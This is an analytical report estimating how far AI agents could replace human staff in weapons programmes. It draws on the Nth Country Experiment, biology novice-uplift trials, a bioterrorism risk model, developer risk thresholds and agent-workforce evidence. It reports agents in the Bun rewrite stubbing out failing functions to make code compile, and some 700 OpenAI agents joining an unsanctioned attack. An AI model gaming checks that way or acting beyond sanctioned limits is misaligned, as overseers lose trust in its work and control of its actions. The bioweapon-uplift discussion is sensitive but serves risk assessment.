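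In general, a headcount is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it can still indicate a rough scale if conditions are similar. The peak headcounts of Los Alamos and the South African programme differed by a factor of up to seventeen, but their totals in person-years differed by a factor of no more than two and a half. This is only one pair of programmes, both run by states that produced their own material, so the margin of error for a small group without such support must be much wider.

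## Experiments: how much expertise a small team or a novice needs

Experiments come closer than historical programmes to showing how many people a task needs, because researchers can fix the size of the team beforehand and see how far it gets. In the 1960s, an American laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon on paper. In 2025, researchers had 153 novices work in a biology laboratory, about half of them with help from AI.

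### Three physicists at Livermore

The Nth Country Experiment was named for a worry of the time that an unknown number of additional countries would acquire nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from published sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified records, the laboratory had expected the experiment to last a year. The physicists finished their draft report in December 1966, and the experiment ended the following spring.

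The official figure for the effort was "three man years". We calculate that the total would have been about six if each man had worked full time while on the project, so they probably spent half their time on it. A State Department notice quoted by the National Security Archive describes them as working part-time.

Officially, the physicists had succeeded. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, said so when he introduced their briefings to government officials, and the State Department notice called the design workable. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had compared the likely explosion to Hiroshima.

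Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thought the evidence for success was much weaker than people assumed. Censors had removed the passages of the report that would settle the question. In the remaining text, two reviewers at the laboratory wrote that their own calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and that the physicists were overconfident in the result. Wellerstein had a hunch that the explosion would have been small, if there had been one at all.

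Frank's recently declassified statement to officials makes the case for success somewhat stronger than it was when Wellerstein wrote. But Frank was presenting his own laboratory's project, and the details are still secret, so outsiders can't tell what he counted as success. The safest reading is that three people produced a design that some experts at Livermore took seriously.

Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory selected its staff strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had the laboratory's computers for their calculations and two decades of literature that nobody at wartime Los Alamos had. The managers made them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that colleagues could not help them by accident, for example through a facial expression.

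Three person-years is about a thousandth of the 2,500 to 5,000 we estimated for Los Alamos, but the two figures cover different work. Los Alamos had to produce working weapons, whereas nobody in the Nth Country Experiment made or tested anything. The experiment's report assumed that a country using the design would also need production facilities for the nuclear material, at a cost of about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. On those assumptions, the design team would have been around 1 per cent of the workforce.

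The size of a small design team is therefore a poor guide to the size of the programme that must follow, as the example of South Africa's three early designers also suggests. It is a better guide to the work AI could take over, because the share of the work here that could be done on a computer, s, must have been close to 1.

### A month at the bench

Biological work depends much more on manual skill, so a paper exercise would test it poorly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore put novices in a real laboratory. The five tasks stood in for the process of producing a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

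The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. All participants could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

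The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rates the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rates that experts and forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

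The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but too few people finished for the difference to mean much. If two more of its members had finished, it would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting far more people to succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, although the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85 per cent. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it does make a fivefold improvement on a typical task unlikely, at least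 with the AI models and users in the study.

The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. Some participants who completed only part of a task might have finished it with more time. Anyone who attended every session had 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work. That is very little time to learn a trade, and a group with a year might do much better, with or without AI.

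The trial also bears on the argument about tacit knowledge. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so watching someone do the work on video may replace some of the mentoring. However, few beginners managed to assemble DNA or produce the virus.

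The tasks were easier than a real project because participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one process. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone who passed could carry out the whole process alone. They also say their results are not a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them are both improving.

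### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A better model might have helped the beginners a great deal if they failed because the model misled them, but not necessarily much if they failed because they lacked practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out why they failed. This reanalysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the models often gave wrong advice, including on a step that needed only a computer. Some failures that had looked like poor laboratory technique had therefore started with the model's mistakes.

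Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but it does not show that there would be one, because a beginner who receives correct advice can still spoil the experiment. We found no published trial of 2026 models with novices in a physical laboratory.

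The effect of AI is much clearer in work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that experts were also tested on, the novices with AI beat the experts, who had only the internet.

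The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported results between these two. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus. The institute checked feasibility in a laboratory, but writing a procedure is still desk work. It also said its internal studies had found novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks. That finding is more worrying than the result from Hong and colleagues, but harder to assess without the details.

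New trials are slow to appear because they take so much work. Luca Righetti, one of the senior researchers on the 2025 trial, wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He proposes running a trial about every six months, and thinks good staff are harder to find than money.

### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

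Even if a future trial found a large effect, researchers would still have to estimate how much more likely an attack had become. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published through the AI governance research organisation GovAI, tries to estimate this with a model of one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus that starts an epidemic.

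The model is a chain of six estimates: the number of people with a given education, the share who could make such a virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti based the estimates on past cases of bioterrorism, interviews and a survey of experts, and, where bioterrorism has no precedent, reference classes of comparable events in other fields.

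He compares the present with a future in which AI coaches people in laboratory work and planning. The condition for the laboratory part is that a randomised trial finds that an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates can make a virus as complex as influenza.

| Input | Baseline | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
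| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Other people who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Biologists who would try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Graduates who would try each year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Other people who would try each year | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

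If nobody takes new precautions, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) reviewed the work and estimated smaller rises, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year.

Righetti puts expected deaths with AI coaching between about 1,000 and 305,000 a year. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the size of the epidemic, which he thinks could kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. The number of people able to make the virus without AI is also uncertain by a factor of about 18.

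Different inputs explain the increase due to AI. About 20 million people have a science or engineering degree, so raising the capable share from 1 to 11 per cent adds about 2 million potential attackers. By our calculation from the rounded inputs, people with these degrees account for roughly two-thirds of the risk in the AI scenario. The model also doubles the rate at which non-biologists try, presumably because more people attempt something that looks achievable. Without that doubling, the final risk would be some 40 to 50 per cent lower. A laboratory trial can measure the capable share but provides almost no evidence about how many people would try.

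The gain measured in the 2025 trial was far below 10 percentage points, but the trial did not quite rule out a gain that large. The interval for the main result extends to a completion rate 2.62 times as high with AI. The internet group's rate was 6.6 per cent, so the rate with AI could be about 17 per cent, a gain of nearly 11 points. This comparison is rough because the trial's simplified tasks were easier than the one in the model.

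Other forecasters also expected the risk of an outbreak to rise less than laboratory success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected a future trial showing a fivefold effect to go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That seems reasonable, because somebody with the skill also needs the intention, the materials and the luck not to be caught.

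Unlike a headcount benchmark, Righetti's calculation assumes that one person or a handful can do the job, and estimates how many such people there are. If the job needed a staff the size of Biopreparat's, most of the capable individuals in his model would pose no threat on their own.

### What the developers conclude

AI companies assess their own models before release and publish the assessments in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons.

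Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about another model, Claude Opus 5, in July. In June, it had found the decision about Claude Mythos 5 much less clear than those about earlier models. It placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

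Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable, which blocks many biological requests, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos. The CB-1 judgement is therefore about what the model can do, and a malicious customer would get less help than that unless they got around the safeguards.

The conclusion on CB-1 is only in apparent conflict with the 2025 trial, in which AI had no clear effect on whether novices finished. The models are more than a year apart and the standards are different, since a model could give meaningful help to a novice who still failed to finish. Anthropic also set its safeguards according to what the model might be able to do, and a company that waited for statistical proof would act too late if the danger were real.

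OpenAI was more tentative about novices at the end of 2025. It described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping them to cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The article also summarises tests in which experts sought help with biological threats from Google and Anthropic models. The models generally sped up the experts' research but confused novices, because their answers flattered the user, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about beginners.

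These assessments are largely the developers' own judgements. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, though outside testers contributed to its conclusions about risk. The company has a commercial interest in the results, since a model that crossed CB-2 would presumably need more restrictions. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it admitted that it was unsure how help measured in a test translates into help in the real world.

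### Advice and replacement labour

An AI model can help a weapons project by making its staff more skilled or by doing work that would otherwise need more people. Both reduce the number of people required, but a staffing record is relevant to each in a very different way.

Suppose a hypothetical project needs 100 skilled person-years. If AI advice made everyone 1.4 times as productive, it would need about 71. If AI instead did all the desk work, and that was 30 per cent of the total, people would have to supply 70. The savings are nearly the same, but only the advice would improve work at the bench. The two also need different amounts of computing power, because one copy of the AI can advise a beginner for as long as needed, whereas replacing 30 person-years of desk work in one year takes 30 AI workers.

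Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of success rates, which is a different quantity from the 1.4 in this example. A beginner who is 1.4 times as likely to succeed does not do the work of 1.4 people, so the trial's result cannot be used in the formula for N.

A headcount benchmark measures labour, so it can't show whether a beginner with a good adviser could have filled one of the skilled posts. Aum Shinrikyo's biological team, for example, might have gained much more from one competent microbiologist than from fifty extra assistants, but the microbiologist would add only one to the headcount.

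CB-2 falls between the two kinds of help. A model that replaced a rare expert would be supplying that person's labour, but the group would value it because nobody else could do the work. Running more copies would add little once the group had that expertise. For a project held up by one missing specialist, the useful benchmark is whether a model can do that specialist's job, however many other people work on the project.

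In desk work, the distinction between AI that advises a person and AI that replaces him partly disappears. Zhang found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, and a novice in that position would do best to hand over the whole task. The Nth Country physicists did desk work, and their three person-years are about the smallest staffing figure recorded for designing a weapon on paper.

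Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial in which AI takes over part of an expert team's laboratory work. Righetti wrote for METR in February 2026 that researchers should start piloting trials in which AI helps expert teams. He expects these trials to be substantially harder than the one with novices, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

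## Observation: how AI agents perform as a workforce

AI companies already run large numbers of agents on ordinary software and research work. The results help estimate two terms in the formula for N, because tasks that agents cannot do lower s and effort they waste raises d. However, much of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models, and nearly all of it concerns programming and AI research, where people can check results far more quickly and cheaply than in a laboratory or factory.

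### How long a task a model can complete

METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve relating success to task length and uses it to find the length at which the model would succeed half the time.

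METR's newest result, added in May 2026, is for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's figure as "at least" 16 hours, or two working days. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Shorter horizons are also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR data accessed in October, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

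A time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, limits the size of each task a model can attempt but not the total amount of work. Los Alamos took two and a half years and South Africa's programme took eighteen, but a programme consists of many tasks, most of them much shorter than the whole. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a model with a 16-hour horizon could attempt a person-year of work if somebody could divide it into about 125 independent pieces.

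Some work is hard to divide in this way. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Staffing records do not show how much of the work in past weapons programmes was like this.

Errors also accumulate when one step depends on another. If a job has ten steps and an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, it will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent a step, it will succeed about once in nine. This assumes that nobody notices a failure between steps. With a reliable check after each step, the agent could try again.

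Trying again helps less than one might expect, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. More identical copies of GPT-5 would probably not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

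A time horizon may also overstate how much experienced labour a model can replace. METR's human contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, so somebody who knew the project could finish sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a 16-hour horizon in software does not imply a similar one in chemical engineering.

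Poleg, who tracks METR's results, puts the doubling time of horizons at about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. At those rates, growth from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings, or roughly two and a half to three and a half years. This is only an extrapolation, and METR considers its starting point unreliable. A model with a one-year horizon would also still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

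### Three person-years in eleven days

One software project shows in unusual detail how copies of an AI model can work together as a staff. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used copies of Anthropic's Claude to rewrite Bun, his widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, in the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code and that the work took one engineer 11 days. Sumner used about 50 workflows, repeating routines that assigned agents to write, review and correct the code, and up to 64 copies ran at once. Using Claude cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

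Sumner reported these figures himself, and he has an interest in the result. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the new program works. He found convincing signs that his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ran the translated version. But the estimate of three person-years is Sumner's own judgement.

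If Sumner is right, the agents did about 750 working days of human labour in 11 days. By our calculation, that equals 68 AI worker-equivalents, or about one for each of the 64 copies. The work cost about $220 per working day replaced. Sumner himself worked 11 days at most, or 1.5 per cent of the labour he thinks a human team would have needed.

In a typical group of four copies, one wrote the first draft of the code, two looked for mistakes and one applied the corrections. People in teams review each other's work too, so this was not necessarily wasteful, but the 64 copies were far from equivalent to 64 programmers working independently.

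About two minutes into the main translation, several copies ran commands that interfered with files the others were using. Sumner gave them stricter rules and divided them among four separate copies of the code. When he later asked them to make the program compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He fixed that by changing an instruction. One advantage of managing copies is that he could correct the whole workforce within hours, without having to persuade or retrain anybody.

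The project suited AI agents very well, because the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do and an existing set of tests made more than a million checks. Even so, users or developers later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced. A weapons programme would rarely have either such an exact specification or such extensive tests.

The last part of the work was also hard to speed up. Once the full tests began, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, but the program took another day and a half to pass every test on Linux, one of three operating systems. Each round of repairs had to wait for new test results, so doubling the number of copies would probably not have halved the remaining time.

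### Thousands of agents in AI companies

Anthropic uses far more agents than Sumner did. The company reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is close to the lower estimate for Biopreparat's entire staff, but an agent may do much more or much less work than an employee.

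The agents seem to have been busy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from the main platform, each agent made about 45 an hour on average, day and night. But many may have been trivial, such as choosing which file to open.

Anthropic also claims that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured, so the 26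 per cent is not the share of its researchers that the company could do without.

These figures are self-reported too. Anthropic calculated the 26 per cent from internal records, including Slack messages. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, thought that an earlier survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Work records avoid some of these problems, but somebody still has to decide which tasks Claude led.

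An estimate of results would be more useful than a count of agents. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated November 2026, estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. It also reports METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. If the estimate is roughly right, tens of thousands of agents have had a much smaller effect than one might expect from tens of thousands of additional researchers. Progress also depends on computing power and on people's decisions, so a doubled pace does not mean that the agents do only as much work as the existing staff.

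The figures from OpenAI suggest that human attention is one of the limits. The company reports that people intervened in over half of its agents' successes on longer tasks, and that more complex tasks needed more steering. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. These results are again self-reported, and an AI system classified whether each task had succeeded.

OpenAI does not report how long an intervention takes. If each task needed 15 minutes of a person's time, one supervisor could handle 32 tasks in an eight-hour day, and 30,000 tasks a day would require more than 900 supervisors. The formula for N does not include this labour. A small group could therefore have enough chips for a large AI workforce but too few competent people to direct it.

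Anthropic has described a possible future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of organisations of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That would require AI to do about a thousand people's work for each employee. The ratio reached about 68 in Sumner's project, an exceptionally suitable job. At OpenAI's research organisation it was 3.1, counting only running time.

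### Good engineering and poor judgement

Research is a harder test than translation because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments.

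The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. They did better than expected, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted they would get stuck in a loop of errors. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. One reviewer objected that the agent had tested a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

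These failures reflect the agents' poor judgement about what was worth doing, not a shortage of labour. Both projects ended with more than half of their model budget unspent, which the agents could have used to run more subagents. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, although the criticisms called for a different approach. More copies with the same judgement would probably have made the same choices.

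Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work they were grading. They may also have preferred their own answers to the questions. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. Newer models might do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

The result matters most for projects that need new ideas. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could start from two decades of published work, and a group that only wanted to repeat something known would need less original judgement than they did. Kirgis and colleagues' agents might be more useful to such a group than one would expect from their marks, at least for the computer work.

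Agents may also be worse than people at improving with practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models' results in a complex board game suggest AI struggles to learn from experience. One game is limited evidence, but the ability to learn this way matters in a programme that lasts for years, as South Africa's did.

### Work that more copies cannot hurry

Doubling the number of AI agents would not necessarily halve the time a project takes, even if the agents were very capable. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that design the same thing produce only one useful design. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

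Trammell gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to think of an improvement, install it and test it, probably over several rounds.

Suppose the factory needs ten rounds, each with one week of planning and three weeks of installation and testing, for a total of 40 weeks. If AI made the planning instantaneous, the project would still take 30 weeks, however many copies of the AI the factory used. A realistic conversion therefore needs a minimum for T, the time available, and physical work will often determine that minimum.

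Some projects can save time by trying several approaches at once. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a Manhattan Project for general AI might become feasible, argues that large resources are most useful when there are several promising routes and tests give quick results. More money speeds up the work less when problems have to be solved in order or each test takes a long time. An AI workforce could explore many designs at once, much as the Manhattan Project pursued its four routes, but somebody would still have to build and test the promising ones.

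Trammell mainly asks whether AI research could accelerate without limit. He expects better tools for dividing and coordinating work to raise the number of researchers a field can use, and thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past. His argument therefore does not show that a particular project would stop benefiting from more agents at 100 or at 10,000. He proposes testing this by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents, but says the question has barely been studied. Without such experiments, any value of d for a large AI workforce is a guess.

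There is another limit if some of the tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research capacity that unlimited computing power could provide in that case:

Maximum capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the amount of human labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The term σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. The table compares the maximum we calculated with what the same people could do without AI.

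| Share of tasks AI can do | Tasks cannot make up for one another (σ close to 0) | Tasks can partly make up for one another (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

With 30 per cent of the tasks automated and σ close to 0, people can put all their time into the other 70 per cent. Each of those tasks then gets 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times, as much labour as before. Adding more AI copies cannot raise total output further, because the human tasks now limit it.

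The formula describes AI research, but the same reasoning applies to a project that combines desk and laboratory work. If s were 0.3, even an unlimited AI workforce would at most double what the project's staff could do, unless tasks could substitute for one another more easily than in the table. The true gain might be smaller, because people in the model move freely to the remaining tasks, whereas a theorist freed from calculations may be of little use at a laboratory bench. It might be larger if AI advice made the laboratory staff more skilled, which the calculation leaves out.

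### Advantages that human teams lack

Some advantages of AI workers may offset these limits. Trammell accepts that copies may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share what they know without years of training. If they needed less time for teaching and meetings than the staff of past programmes did, d could fall below 1.

METR also finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. This speed shortens even a chain of reasoning that cannot be divided, so Trammell's argument is weaker for design work than for factory trials. Large groups of agents can also coordinate. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack in July.

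Identical copies of an AI agent are likely to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks copies are now much less diverse than a human team of the same size, but he expects developers to make them more varied eventually.

Evidence from actual projects is a little more encouraging than this comparison suggests. Sumner gave his reviewing agents only the code changes, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious errors that another copy of the same model had made. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers identified many of the faults that human experts later criticised, but the agents did not act on the reviews well. Copies can therefore check one another to some extent, if whoever organises the work makes sure that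 criticism changes the plan.

### Directing physical work

All these projects took place on computers. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could rent more hardware when they needed it, and Sumner's could test a change without waiting for a delivery or growing anything. The agents' success does not show how well they would direct a laboratory, where they would depend on people or machines to carry out their instructions and report the results.

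Automated equipment could move some laboratory work into s, because an agent could control the equipment from a computer. People would still have to build, supply and repair it, and the agent would have to wait for each experiment to finish. According to The Next Web, Anthropic similarly says that an AI system, however intelligent, cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting for those decades to pass.

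The 2025 trial with novices is closer to physical work because participants acted on a model's advice in the lab. But they were beginners who chose when to consult the model, so their low success rate does not show what agents could achieve by directing trained technicians.

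## How many AI workers and chips the three programmes would translate into

If one H100-equivalent could do the work of 15 people, an AI workforce the size of the Manhattan Project at its peak would need about 8,300 chips. Matching Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers would take about 600 chips, and matching Aum Shinrikyo's laboratory team would take a third of one. These results depend heavily on the figure of 15, which is k in the conversion formula. It comes from an Epoch AI estimate that could be nearly 20 times too high or 40 times too low.

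### How Epoch AI counted digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI's hardware could do, counting only tasks that AI could already perform. It estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produced each day, then divided by the number of tokens that correspond to one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output from both hardware and usage. It used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, 44 per cent of its total computing power. If these chips achieved 5 to 30 per cent of their theoretical speed, they could perform about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

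The usage figures gave a total within that range. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens each. It added 25% for customers who reach the models through their own software, which makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models were reportedly processing about 35 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least plausible.

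The number of workers depends on how many tokens equal one person's day of work. At 240,000 tokens, the figure based on the speed of human thought, 19 trillion tokens equal a day's work by about 80 million people. At 800,000 to 8 million tokens, the number GPT-5 would use on eight hours' worth of METR's software tasks, they equal a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined these figures into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

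Dividing 7 million workers by 480,000 chips gives about 15 workers per chip, and the ends of the interval give 0.8 and 625. An estimate based only on thinking speed would be 165, and one based only on the software tasks would be 5 to 50. The software tasks are the better guide for a weapons programme, which needs finished work. Fifteen is close to the geometric mean of their range, so it is a reasonable central value for work that resembles software.

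### Other estimates of workers per chip

Milkweed's *Compute as People* calculated from prices that half an hour on an H100 was equivalent to an hour of expert labour. On METR's tasks, about $80 of model usage did 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour, and renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that per hour. A chip running day and night would therefore do 48 hours of work a day, enough to replace six people working eight-hour days. The number of people replaced would be higher if the usage price included a large profit, and lower if Amazon's rental price did. The calculation only partly supports Epoch AI's estimate, because both rely on METR's tasks.

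*Counting AGIs* is an essay on the possible number of artificial general intelligences, systems that could do virtually anything a human professional can. It describes an earlier estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that the computing power used to train GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 tokens a second, close to the speed of human thought. About 3,000 H100s at full theoretical speed would supply that much computing power, so each chip would run 100 copies. At Epoch AI's range of 5 to 30 per cent of that speed, each chip would run 5 to 30 copies. Running around the clock, these could do the thinking of 15 to 90 people on eight-hour days.

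In *Compute Forecast*, written for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) projected that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6 per cent of its computing power. He expected the largest companies to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents each, so each copy would use roughly one H100-equivalent. A copy running around the clock would do as much thinking as 150 people working eight-hour days. This is close to the 165 that Epoch AI's figures give for thinking speed, but Dean's projection assumes specialised chips and much more efficient models.

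An older method compares chips with the human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the 10^25 operations a day that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's hardware would support about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million is 70 times as large, though Epoch AI describes the difference as around 500 times. The gap narrows further because a simulated brain that ran all day would work three eight-hour shifts, which raises the total to about 350,000 workers, or 0.7 per chip. The method is less useful than the others because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and today's models don't work by simulating one.

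The lowest estimate comes from an online comment, *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, which assumes that the first AI systems to match top human experts will cost ten times as much to run as the experts. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing in a year, or $570,000 an hour. If that spending tripled annually for three years, it would reach about $15 million an hour. An expert costs $300 an hour, so an equivalent AI system would cost $3,000 an hour, and the budget would pay for 5,000 of them at once. Each could work about four times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal about 20,000 human experts.

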